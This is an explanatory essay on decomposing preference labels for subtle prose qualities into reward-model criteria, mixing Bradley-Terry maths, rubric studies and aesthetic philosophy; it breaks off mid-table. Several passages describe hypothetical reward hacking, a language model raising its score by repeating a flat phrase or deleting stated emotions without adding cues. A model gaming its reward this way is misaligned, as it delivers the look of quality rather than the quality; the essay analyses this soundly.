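# Breaking preference labels on subtle qualities into features that reward models can learn

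## Preference labels, reward models and what it means to decompose a judgement

A reward model scores texts or other outputs as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several drafts it has produced. Most reward models start from preference labels. A preference label records that a person or group chose one work over another, or rated it higher, but not their reasons. Researchers collect some labels by paying raters to compare texts, and take others from existing sources such as upvotes on a story forum or the winners of a prize.

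The reasons missing from preference labels matter most for qualities that people recognise more easily than they explain. Readers may agree that one story is more subtle or controlled than another but be unable to say why. A developer who wants a model to write that kind of story can train a reward model directly on the readers' verdicts and leave the reasons unstated. Or the developer can break the verdict into criteria, such as "the dialogue implies more than it says", score each one separately and combine the results. Much of the appeal of using criteria is that people can inspect and correct the scores. But the scores are only useful if the criteria capture what the readers were responding to.

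### One grief, two passages

The following two passages are inventions for the sake of illustration. The stated version runs:

> Ruth had lost her husband, and the grief was overwhelming. The kitchen was the worst room because everything in it reminded her of him. Each morning she felt his absence so sharply that she wanted to cry.

The implied version runs:

> Ruth filled the kettle to the two-cup mark, stood a moment, and tipped half of it into the sink. Then she cleaned the windowsill. She lifted the plant and wiped beneath it. She wiped around his glasses.

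Both versions are 37 words long, so nobody can prefer one for its length. The stated version names the grief and describes its size. The implied version never mentions a death. A reader infers it from the extra cup of water and from the odd way Ruth cleans, moving the plant but leaving the glasses where they are. The last sentence depends on the one before it, because without the plant, the glasses would just be something she didn't bother to pick up.

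As a working definition, "subtlety" can mean that a text leaves something unstated but gives the reader enough to infer it. "Ruth cleaned the windowsill" also leaves the grief unstated, but it isn't subtle because the reader has too little to infer the grief from. "Control" can mean that the choices in a text look deliberate and proportionate: the details seem chosen, and the prose gives its subject no more emphasis than it warrants. Deciding what counts as "enough" or "proportionate" still takes a good deal of judgement, which is part of the difficulty. The stated version might well be better for some readers, such as a young child or an editor who wants a synopsis.

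### From a verdict to a score

Suppose a developer shows a rater both passages and records which one the rater prefers. Developers often collect labels this way because people find it easier to be consistent when comparing passages than when scoring them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained an early system at OpenAI to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, so they had raters pick the best of four continuations.

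The Bradley-Terry model, which began as a way of modelling contests between players, converts such choices into scores. It assumes that each text has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing text A over text B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring text's chance rises to 73% with a lead of 1.0, 88% with a lead of 2.0 and 95% with a lead of 3.0. Adding ten points to every text's score changes none of these percentages, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects, and advises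 against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

A scalar reward model learns from preference labels and gives one number and no reasons. To build one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer that converts the model's final internal state into a single number. Training then works through the labelled pairs. The model scores the text that the rater chose and the text that the rater rejected, and training adjusts the model so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

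loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the rater chose the implied version, but the reward model scores that version −0.6 and the stated version 0.4. The difference is −1.0, so the model assigns only a 27% probability to the rater's choice, and the loss is 1.31. If later training changes the difference to +1.0, the loss falls to 0.31. This is logistic regression on score differences.

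The correction carries no information about the plant or the glasses. Over thousands of pairs, training strengthens whatever features set the chosen texts apart. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the scalar score as many dimensions of quality compressed into one number, ideally their weighted sum. It also warns that if many preferred responses share a trait such as high detail or a polite tone, the model may reward that trait everywhere, even where it is irrelevant. In fiction the trait could easily be a confound, something that predicts the label without being part of the quality. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of horror prompts that might draw both more first-person stories and more upvotes. A reward model fitted to those upvotes could give higher scores to stories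 for using the word "I".

The Bradley-Terry formula also rests on assumptions about the raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four, which it says are often violated in practice: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and it doesn't matter which rater supplied the label. The last assumption fails on the two passages about Ruth if one rater likes plain statement and another likes implication. Training may not need such precise scores, however. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only has to rank texts correctly, whatever the spacing between their scores.

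### The same judgement in parts

The decomposed form replaces the single learned number with a sum:

reward = sum over criteria of (weight × criterion score)

Here is one way to score the two passages, with each criterion marked from 0 to 1. The weights and marks are illustrative.

| Criterion | Weight | Stated version | Implied version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no word from a fixed list of emotion words | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
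| A reader can infer the loss from actions or objects | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Each detail looks chosen, with no excess emphasis | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A first-time reader can tell what has happened | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.82** |

The implied version scores 0.50 higher overall, although the table shows that it scores lower on clarity. The sigmoid converts a difference of 0.50 into a prediction that 62% of raters would choose the implied version. Doubling every weight would raise the difference to 1.0 and the prediction to 73%, without changing how the passages rank.

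A developer can fit the weights to preference labels. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model score responses on 13 features, including readability, factuality and excessive length. On one of their two datasets, they also added a simple count of length. They then ran a logistic regression on the differences between the feature scores of the two responses in each pair. This is still the Bradley-Terry model, but r is now a weighted sum with a handful of fitted coefficients that anyone can read, instead of the output of a retrained language model. The sum gives each criterion the same weight regardless of the scores on the others, and philosophers have long doubted that aesthetic qualities combine this way.

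A rubric is a set of criteria with a rule for combining their scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics with language models and distinguishes them by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions on a scale, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no propositions. The table above is analytic apart from its first row, which is atomic. Chen and colleagues also want criteria to be independent, but the table's criteria overlap, since the glasses on the windowsill earn credit both for inference and as a chosen detail. Rewording the criteria might reduce the overlap, though in a passage this short most of the good sentences serve several purposes.

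How to combine the marks is a separate decision. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric of 7 to 20 items. In one variant, a language model judged whether each item was met, and the reward was the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all the items. An "essential" item weighed 1.0, an "important" one 0.7, an "optional" one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. In another, the judge read all the items and gave a single overall mark. The single mark gave stronger results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues remark that fixed weights can be brittle. However, the decomposition is then only partial, because the judge weighs the items itself and nobody can see the weights it uses.

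### Criteria for programs and criteria for judges

The first row of the table is a program-checkable criterion, since a deterministic program can compare the words of a passage with a list. Such checks take little compute and give the same answer every time. The sentence "Ruth had lost her husband, and it was very hard" passes this check but is no subtler than the original. The other three rows are judge-checkable criteria. They can be stated in words, but a person or a language model has to read them together with the passage to score it.

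Spangher and colleagues wrote each of their criteria both as a program and as an instruction to a language model. For upvotes on stories, the strongest programs included one that approximated the shape of the plot from paragraphing and the density of action, and one that checked how specific the world-building was. The strongest instructions sounded much more like what an editor would say, and their criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, prose that reads smoothly aloud, and small tensions that keep people reading.

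Judgements on a judge-checkable criterion are subject to the judge's weaknesses. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several that affect language models, including a preference for responses in a particular position, for longer responses and for the model's own writing. Whether a criterion is checkable also depends on the judge. For example, "The details look chosen" may be a usable instruction for an experienced editor but close to useless for a small model.

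Language models can also be trained on preference labels to give a verdict as text, with or without written reasoning first. These are called generative reward models. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark built on pairs of stories, includes both kinds alongside a scalar reward model. One outputs only "A" or "B". The other was trained on rationales from a larger model, GPT-4.1, and writes out its reasoning before choosing. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes how developers can get a numerical score from a generative reward model by taking the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the letter for the preferred text.

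A generative reward model's written reasoning may be a helpful decomposition of its judgement, but it need not use a fixed set of criteria or state their weights. It might contain praise for the glasses in one comparison and for the rhythm in the next. Training the model to reproduce rationales followed by verdicts also does not guarantee that the verdict follows from the rationale.

### Definition, prediction and optimisation

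Whether a judgement "can be decomposed" is three separate questions, which can have different answers. The question of definition is whether having some set of features is all there is to a quality such as subtlety. The question of prediction is whether someone can forecast the labels from features. The question of optimisation is whether a score built from features still tracks the quality once a developer trains a model to raise that score.

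A feature can predict preference labels without defining the quality they are meant to capture. On a forum where careful writers happen to avoid emotion words, a list of those words might predict upvotes fairly well, but avoiding words like "grief" is not what makes writing subtle. Conversely, a perfect definition of subtlety might predict upvotes badly, because upvotes also depend on genre and time of posting.

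A score that predicts well can also be a poor training target. The word list works as a predictor only while writers aren't trying to satisfy it. A model trained to satisfy it can reward hack by writing "it was very hard" over and over, which raises the reward score without improving the quality that the score stands for. In its review of earlier work, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers have long distinguished accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons from a model's performance after training. The damage also depends on how heavily the score is optimised. A rough score that would ruin a long training run may do little harm when it is used only to choose between two drafts.

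### How to tell whether features predict the labels

Researchers usually test a reward model's predictions by measuring held-out accuracy. They set some labelled comparisons aside before training, then measure how often the model gives the higher score to the text the rater chose, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Many found labels don't come in pairs, and for these, accuracy can mislead. If 5% of stories win a prize, a program that always answers "no prize" is 95% accurate but can't tell winners from losers. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked preferred item outscores a randomly picked rejected one. Suppose three winning stories score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two losing stories score 0.5 and 0.2. The winner scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A useless score has an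 AUC of 0.5. Spangher and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the AUC of their fullest model and treat the result as the recoverable signal. Their articulability gap is the part of that signal that stated criteria fail to capture. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, doubling all the weights in a rubric leaves it unchanged. However, the pairs can include a horror story and a romance, so a model may earn a good AUC by recognising popular genres. Comparing stories written for the same prompt reduces this problem somewhat.

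Neither measure can reach 100% when human judges disagree. The highest accuracy any predictor can reach given that disagreement is called the noise ceiling. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of pairs of summaries.

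A simple model converts agreement into a ceiling. Suppose that every pair has a shared verdict, and that each rater follows it with probability p, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree when both follow the shared verdict or both depart from it, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.73 and solving gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.84

So a predictor that knew the shared verdict on every pair would still match a single rater only about 84% of the time. A reward model with 80% accuracy on such labels would be 4 points short of the best possible result, not 20. (The 73% here is a different quantity from the 73% in the Bradley-Terry example. A pair whose scores differ by 1.0 splits raters 73 to 27, and two raters picked at random would agree on it just 61% of the time.)

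The 84% figure depends on p being the same for every pair. Suppose instead that 46 pairs in every 100 are so clear that everyone agrees, and that raters are equally likely to choose either option in the other 54. Two raters would again agree 73% of the time, since 46 plus half of 54 is 73. But even a perfect predictor would match one rater only 73% of the time. Agreement of 73% is therefore compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 73% to 84%.

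*Learning to summarize from human feedback* helps to choose between these cases. When its researchers replaced a single labeler's verdict with the majority verdict of three, the labelers' agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If people were tossing coins over the unclear pairs, voting would have gained nothing. If p were constant, and the same for labelers and researchers, voting should have raised agreement to about 78%. The actual figure is close to that, so the higher ceiling is probably more accurate for those summaries. But p can't be exactly constant, because agreement between researchers ran from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons with each other. Discussion may have brought out reasons that the labels alone lacked, or it may only have made the researchers conform.

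The other weak point is the assumption that raters judge independently. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of their labelers quickly checked a summary's accuracy by looking for sentences copied from the source. When many raters share a shortcut, they agree more often, which raises the apparent ceiling, and a reward model can get close to that ceiling by learning the shortcut.

The ceiling also tends to drop as the differences get finer. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) measures it for synthetic speech, as the share of individual listeners who side with the majority on pairs where there is a clear majority. That share was 0.887 for recordings full of audible faults and 0.764 for clean commercial voices. On the clean voices, the majorities of two random halves of the same fifteen listeners agreed only 53% of the time, barely better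 than chance. These percentages won't carry over to fiction, but fiction also varies in how fine the differences are. The two passages about Ruth are as far apart as a faulty recording and a clean one, and two stories by practised writers may be as close as two commercial voices. If a reward model does poorly on stories that close, the reason may be that readers don't agree on them much either.

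## Philosophical arguments about whether aesthetic qualities reduce to features

When readers can't say what makes one story subtler than another, they may not have found the right list of features yet, or no such list may exist. The British philosopher Frank Sibley gave the best-known argument that none exists. Ever since, philosophers have disputed how widely his argument applies.

### Sibley's case against sufficient conditions

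*Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters or that a painting uses pale colours. Telling that a poem is tightly knit, or that an episode in a novel strikes a false note, also takes what Sibley called taste, the ability to notice a quality whether or not one likes it. He called words that require taste aesthetic terms, such as "unified", "delicate", "moving" and "sentimental". "Subtle" and "controlled" seem to be aesthetic terms too when readers apply them to prose.

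Sibley accepted that aesthetic qualities depend on plain features. If a vase is delicate, something about its colour or shape makes it so, and a good critic can often point it out. But he denied that a description of plain features could ever settle whether an object has an aesthetic quality. Someone told that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled can still reasonably wonder whether it is delicate, however many more details of this kind they hear.

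Many ordinary words also lack strict definitions, so Sibley had to show that aesthetic terms are a special case. He compared them with "intelligent" and "contract". People can be intelligent in many ways, but a relevant ability, such as being good at chess, can only count in favor of calling someone intelligent, and nobody can deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud or duress voids it. But no collection of plain features is ever enough to establish that an object is delicate, even if we know that none of its features count against delicacy.

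The most useful part of his case is that neighbouring qualities can share the same typical features. Pale colour, slimness and a lack of sharp contrast are as typical of insipid or washed-out things as of delicate ones. Similarly, in fiction, short sentences, few adjectives and unnamed emotions are common in both controlled and flat prose, so both would score highly on a checklist of these features.

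Other features don't typically count for or against an aesthetic quality. Regular metre and rhyme can make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and the same shade can make one picture delicate but spoil another. Sibley did not think that more words for shades and curves would help, because the quality depends on an exact combination of features, and a slight change to that combination might make all the difference.

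He did allow that features can rule a term out. If a painting consists only of very pale blue and grey bars on a pale fawn ground, it can't be garish. Similarly, a passage that states every feeling outright and leaves nothing to infer can't be subtle about those feelings. A developer could use such conditions as vetoes, but they only work when the feature is present throughout. A painting can be garish even though much of it is pale. A subtle story can contain the word "grief", so a veto that fails a story for a single emotion word is much too strict.

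These arguments concern definition, but Sibley also briefly discussed prediction. He imagined a man without taste who works out rules for using "delicate" by observing how other people use it. Sibley conceded that this man "might frequently say the right things", but objected that he would be guessing and that a small change in an object could ruin his calculations without warning. Sibley added that the man might as easily have been wrong as right. Read as a claim about accuracy, this conflicts with the concession that he might frequently be right, so Sibley probably meant that the man's success is fragile.

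A reward model is in much the same position as this man. If it only has to rank stories like those it was trained on, being right frequently may be good enough. Fragility matters more when the reward model is used to train a language model, because training can push the language model towards texts unlike the labelled ones. If delicate and insipid works share most of their plain features, a language model that learns to produce those features could easily end up writing insipid prose.

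### The same feature in different genres

Picasso's *Guernica* is a violent and disturbing painting. In "Categories of Art" (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton imagined a society that had no paintings but did have "guernicas", works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's painting on surfaces that stick out from the wall like relief maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) recounts Walton's view that people who saw Picasso's flat canvas as a guernica would find it cold and lifeless, or perhaps restful.

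Walton concluded that the qualities people perceive in a work depend on the category they place it in. He held that a work really has the qualities people perceive when they place it in the correct category, which depends partly on what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognised.

"The king was sad" is ordinary narration in a fairy tale but might be clumsy in a contemporary short story. A single weight for emotion words would be wrong in at least one of these genres. The developer can fix this by fitting separate weights for each genre, if someone has recorded the genre. Walton's argument also implies that even with every word unchanged, the stated version of Ruth's grief might show a good deal of control if it were a parody of bad memoirs. A reward model that reads only the passage lacks the information to tell the parody from the memoir.

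Culture may matter as well as genre. *Aesthetic concepts* (Eaton, 1998) describes theorists who deny that these concepts are universal, since a term such as "harmony" may mean something different in another culture or not be used there at all. If they are right, labels pooled from readers with different traditions could mix several qualities under one name. None of this rules out prediction, but the predictor needs more than the text.

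### General criteria

In *Aesthetics* (1958), the American philosopher Monroe Beardsley proposed three general criteria for judging art: unity, complexity and intensity. He later explained that increasing one of them always improves a work as long as the other two don't fall. A critic might object that some works are too unified. Beardsley could reply that such works are worse because they have lost complexity.

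Beardsley's claim requires only that overall value rise with each criterion. Multiplying the three scores would also satisfy it, as long as they are all above zero, so someone could accept his criteria and still reject a weighted sum.

Beardsley's view is also compatible with most of what Sibley argued, because Sibley was writing about the step from plain features to aesthetic qualities, and Beardsley about the step from aesthetic qualities to an overall verdict. "Unified" is the first term on Sibley's list of aesthetic terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sibley later accepted general criteria for the step to a verdict. He observed that "good because comical" makes sense as a reason, while "good because it lasts twelve minutes" does not. He still thought that comic elements could make a particular work worse, so a critic has to judge whether they do.

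The two steps correspond roughly to the two kinds of criteria in a rubric. Sibley's argument applies directly to program-checkable criteria, which describe plain features. It does not apply to a judge-checkable criterion such as "each detail looks chosen", because that criterion already contains an aesthetic judgement and the judge supplies the taste. But the decomposition is then incomplete, since it does not explain how the judge recognises a chosen detail.

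Arnold Isenberg, another American philosopher, doubted in 1949 that critics use general principles at all. A critic might praise a painting for the wavelike contour formed by its figures, but nobody believes that every painting with such a contour is better for it. Isenberg thought the critic was telling people where to look, so that they could see the quality for themselves. Sibley similarly described critics as pointing to details, using metaphors, and asking how flat a picture would be if one yellow were lighter. On this account, a criterion can still improve a judge's verdict by directing attention. For example, a note about the plant and the glasses might help a reader of Ruth's story without implying that such details improve every story.

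Later defenders of principles tried to avoid Isenberg's counterexamples. Stephen Davies limited principles to types of work, such as romantic symphonies or Hollywood Westerns, but the encyclopedia objects that narrower principles have fewer counterexamples and may still have some. John Bender proposed principles of the form "works with this property tend to be better for it". The encyclopedia objects that critics don't call a work they have seen "probably good". This is a fair objection about how critics talk, but it hardly matters for prediction, because the weights that a developer fits to labels describe such tendencies.

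The encyclopedia also identifies a problem with using principles in place of judgement. To learn which properties go with good works, a critic must first judge some works good without relying on those properties. The resulting principle can be no sounder than the judgements behind it. Reward models depend on human verdicts in the same way. However, a rule drawn from many verdicts can be more reliable than any single verdict if the errors are largely independent, as when majority voting improved the labels on summaries.

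### Whether learning from examples requires a pattern

People learn the word "subtle" by hearing others use it, not from a definition, and eventually apply it to stories they haven't seen before. Some philosophers take this ability as evidence that the things a word applies to must share a pattern. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made this argument about moral concepts in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). In their example, breaking a promise seems wrong until one learns that it saved a life, and wrong again when one learns that many more people died as a result. Each time, the judgment changes because of a fact that someone could describe in plain terms.

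Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their argument in order to criticise it. People meet only a limited number of examples of games, but they can tell whether a new activity is a game. The best explanation, on this argument, is that the examples share something, however complex, which learners have picked up. What they share may be a list of alternatives. Perhaps every game either is competitive, has scores or is played for amusement. A list of all known games would not do, because it would not help people classify a new one.

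The argument is meant to cover any concept that people learn this way, so it should extend to "subtle". But it assumes that people apply the concept competently to new cases, which is less certain for aesthetic terms because, as Sibley observed, disputes about them sometimes go unsettled. The argument supports a shared pattern only to the extent that readers agree about new stories. If they agree no more often than chance, there is no shared competence to explain, although each reader may still follow a pattern of their own.

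People's inability to state a pattern is weak evidence that no pattern exists. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell", and his examples include recognising a face and riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, and for a given lean, the curvature of their path must be inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride, but an observer can still state it. Readers may also follow rules they can't state, and experts in several fields have poor insight into their own judgements.

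Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguished several reasons why knowledge stays tacit. Sometimes nobody has spelled it out or realised that a learner needs it. Collins found that physicists in the early 1970s couldn't get a new type of laser to work from published papers alone, and needed contact with people who had built one. Other knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, stays tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. He thought a third kind, collective tacit knowledge, was the hardest to write down, because people acquire it by living in a society and keeping up with its practices, as they do when they learn to cycle in city traffic.

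An editor's sense of control could involve both unstated and collective knowledge. Better interviews might bring out criteria that the editor has never mentioned. Collective knowledge is a problem for any fixed rubric because shared practice can change. Leaving a dead man's glasses untouched may seem restrained the first time but become a cliché once hundreds of stories do it. New labels could correct a predictor for this, but a widely used language model optimised against that predictor might itself write the hundreds of stories.

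Tsu doubts that competence requires anything common to all the cases. He cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one. This suggests that they learn the features of typical birds, which some birds lack. He also cites John Horty's work on default rules, on which people assume that a bird flies until they learn that it is a penguin. Both accounts explain competence without a feature that every bird shares, so both give reason to doubt that a strict definition can be found. But resemblance to typical examples and defaults with exceptions are also regularities that a reward model could learn from labels, so Tsu's argument does little to weaken the case for prediction.

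### Patterns that are visible only from inside

The philosopher John McDowell offered a more radical reply. He accepted that two actions can't differ in kindness unless they also differ in some other way. But he argued that if we describe kind actions without using evaluative terms, those descriptions may share no pattern that groups the actions together, however many we list. Recognizing the next kind action may therefore require understanding kindness. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis.

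Tsu illustrates this with filial piety. An older man dresses in colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Someone familiar with Chinese tradition may see this as an act of piety. An outsider could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why they are pious. Similarly, a reader who had never thought about bereavement could list the objects that Ruth moves and those she doesn't, and miss why it matters that the glasses are his.

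Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* finds no direct argument in the literature for the thesis that value words are shapeless, meaning that the things each word applies to share no pattern in their non-evaluative features. McDowell showed only that such a pattern need not exist, not that none does. Väyrynen adds that a pattern too complex for anyone to put into words is still a pattern. He also argues that words such as "pain" and "belief" may be shapeless in the same sense, in which case shapelessness would not be unique to value words.

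The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the thesis. On the weaker version, no plain pattern is part of what an evaluative word means, but someone could still discover one by studying the cases, as the man without taste tried to do. On the stronger version, there is no plain pattern to discover. Prediction could still be possible, because the thesis concerns every possible case and a reward model only has to do well on the stories it is given. But the stronger version gives a reason to expect failures on unfamiliar kinds of story.

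Shapelessness also allows criteria written in evaluative language, since a judge who shares the outlook behind them can apply them. It is hard to settle by argument whether a language model shares that outlook. A model trained on a lot of human writing may have learned enough to recognise restraint in a kind of story it hasn't seen, or it may have learned only which phrases critics attach to familiar examples. Testing it on stories from an unfamiliar tradition would be more informative than asking it to define restraint.

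### Restraint and cues

Sibley's example of a poem with regular metre shows that the same feature can help one work and harm another. The illustrative passages and scores below show what this rules out. Let R be 1 if a passage shows restraint by not naming the feeling, and 0 if it names it. Let C be 1 if the passage gives cues that let a reader infer the feeling, and 0 if it doesn't.

| R | C | Passage | Score with interaction |
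|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She lifted the plant and wiped beneath it. She wiped around his glasses. | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | She lifted the plant and wiped beneath it. She wiped around his glasses. Her grief was overwhelming. | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | She wiped the windowsill. Her grief was overwhelming. | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | She wiped the windowsill. | −1 |

Suppose readers prefer R1C1 to R0C1, because the last sentence spells out what the glasses already imply. Suppose they also prefer R0C0 to R1C0, because without cues, the plain statement is the only sign of grief. An additive score has the form:

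score = a + w_R × R + w_C × C

For R1C1 to beat R0C1, a + w_R + w_C must exceed a + w_C, so w_R must be positive. For R0C0 to beat R1C0, a must exceed a + w_R, so w_R must be negative. Since w_R can't be both, no additive score reproduces the two rankings. Rescaling the marks for restraint doesn't help, because restraint would still have to add more than its absence in one case and less in the other. Passing the difference through the Bradley-Terry sigmoid doesn't help either, because it never changes which text scores higher.

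An interaction term repairs the score:

score = a + w_R × R + w_C × C + w_RC × R × C

The new term affects the score only when a passage has both restraint and cues. The two rankings now require w_R to be negative and w_R + w_RC to be positive. Setting a = 0, w_R = −1, w_C = 1 and w_RC = 2 gives the scores in the table.

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about reasons. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it in one conversation and a reason not to in another. Jonathan Dancy and other particularists, who doubt that morality consists of principles, have used such reversals to support their view. The standard reply, given in the encyclopedia's entry on particularism, is that the reversals may themselves follow a rule. The reversals in the table follow a rule with only three weights. Beardsley could also accommodate the example, because he allowed for secondary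 criteria, which are features that improve a work only when certain other features are present. Restraint could be one of these, improving a work only when cues are present.

The accuracy lost by leaving out the interaction depends on how often the direction reverses. Suppose readers always follow the two rankings, and that 80 of every 100 labelled pairs compare R1C1 with R0C1, while the other 20 compare R0C0 with R1C0. An additive model fitted to these labels gives restraint a weight of about 1.39, and gets the 80 pairs right and the 20 wrong. If the split were 50 to 50, the weight would be zero and the model would do no better than chance. The proof shows that an additive score must sometimes fail, but finding out how often requires real labels.

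Even the 80% model could cause problems in training. If cues also have a positive weight, it still scores a passage with both restraint and cues highest, which is what readers want. But deleting "Her grief was overwhelming" is much easier than inventing the glasses, so a language model could learn to get the reward for restraint without adding cues. It would then write "She wiped the windowsill", the passage that readers like least.

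Adding every possible interaction soon becomes impractical, because n criteria form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 2ⁿ − n − 1 interactions if larger groups are included.

| Criteria | Pairs | All interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

With yes-or-no criteria, a score that includes all the interactions has as many adjustable numbers as there are combinations of answers. It can reproduce any ranking of those combinations, but only by storing a separate value for each one, so it can't predict how readers will rank a combination missing from the labels. To predict that, a developer has to assume that most interactions are zero or small. Sibley in effect doubts this assumption when he remarks that a slight change might make all the difference.

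Interactions between criteria also make a rubric harder to interpret. Selim Berker has argued that if no finite rule combines reasons into a verdict, it is hard to say what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything. A rubric with many interactions does have such a rule, but it has a milder form of the same problem. If the effect of restraint depends on a dozen other criteria, an editor can't tell from restraint's weight alone whether it helps.

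A developer can instead write the interaction into a single criterion, such as "feelings go unnamed where the text gives cues to them". Some moral philosophers similarly fold the context into one larger reason that always counts in the same direction. One worry about this approach, noted in the encyclopedia, is that larger reasons recur less often. A criterion that mentions restraint, cues, genre and narrator might have no exceptions, but if it applies to only three stories in a collection, there are too few labels to estimate its weight.

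## Studies of human judges who score by criteria

A rule that combines restraint and cues correctly is no use if two readers can't agree on whether a passage has them. Psychologists and education researchers studied this kind of agreement, mostly in medical diagnoses and student essays, decades before anyone trained a reward model. The most detailed evidence on short stories is more recent.

### Fourteen questions about a short story

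Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, built a rubric for fiction by asking eight experts, including professors of creative writing, fiction students and a screenwriter, how they would measure creativity in a story. The experts proposed measures under four headings from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used psychological test: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Each had 20 minutes to write up to five measures per heading with no story in front of them, and then revised the list against a short piece from *The New Yorker*.

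The experts produced 126 measures, many of them near-duplicates. Three of the researchers sorted these into 14 groups, kept the most fully worded measure in each, and turned it into a yes-or-no question, using GPT-4 for some of the rewording. They called the result the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. One question is whether the ending feels earned, and another is whether the story has subtext as well as a surface meaning. A judge can check each of the 14 criteria, and a story's total is the number it passes. Each question therefore has the same weight, and the effect of passing one doesn't depend on the answers to the others.

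Ten other experts then applied the questions to 48 stories. Twelve were by professional authors and had appeared in *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more from one-sentence summaries of the same plots, at similar lengths. For each plot, experts read the four stories in shuffled order, without the authors' names, and gave a written reason for every answer. Three experts assessed each story, giving 2,016 verdicts in total.

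The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for stories by Claude 1.3, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5. When the same three models applied the tests themselves, their verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts'. Both results date from 2023 and don't describe current models, but the wide gap in pass rates between professional and model-written stories affects how to interpret the experts' agreement with one another.

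Chakrabarty and colleagues measured that agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.41 over the 14 tests. The experts agreed most about subtext and originality of theme, at 0.66 each, and least, at 0.27, about whether the story held together and whether it balanced scene with summary. Experts can evidently agree that a quality matters but disagree about which stories have it. Six of the eight people who helped design the test had proposed some version of character development, but its kappa was only 0.31. Only one had proposed the question about endings, which had a kappa of 0.48.

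The high figure for subtext is limited evidence that experts can score subtlety consistently, because they had a very easy distinction to make. On that test, 89% of the verdicts on the professional stories were passes, compared with 3% to 11% for the three models. The published pass rates allow a rough check on how much this contributed. The check assumes that the experts shared no view about individual stories, and that each passed a story at random at the average rate for its source. Two such experts would still agree on subtext 86% of the time, compared with 60% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.65. The table applies the same calculation to seven of the tests.

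| Test | Reported kappa | Kappa from source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Subtext | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Originality of theme | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ending | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Range of perspectives | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Character development | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Scene and summary | 0.27 | 0.35 |

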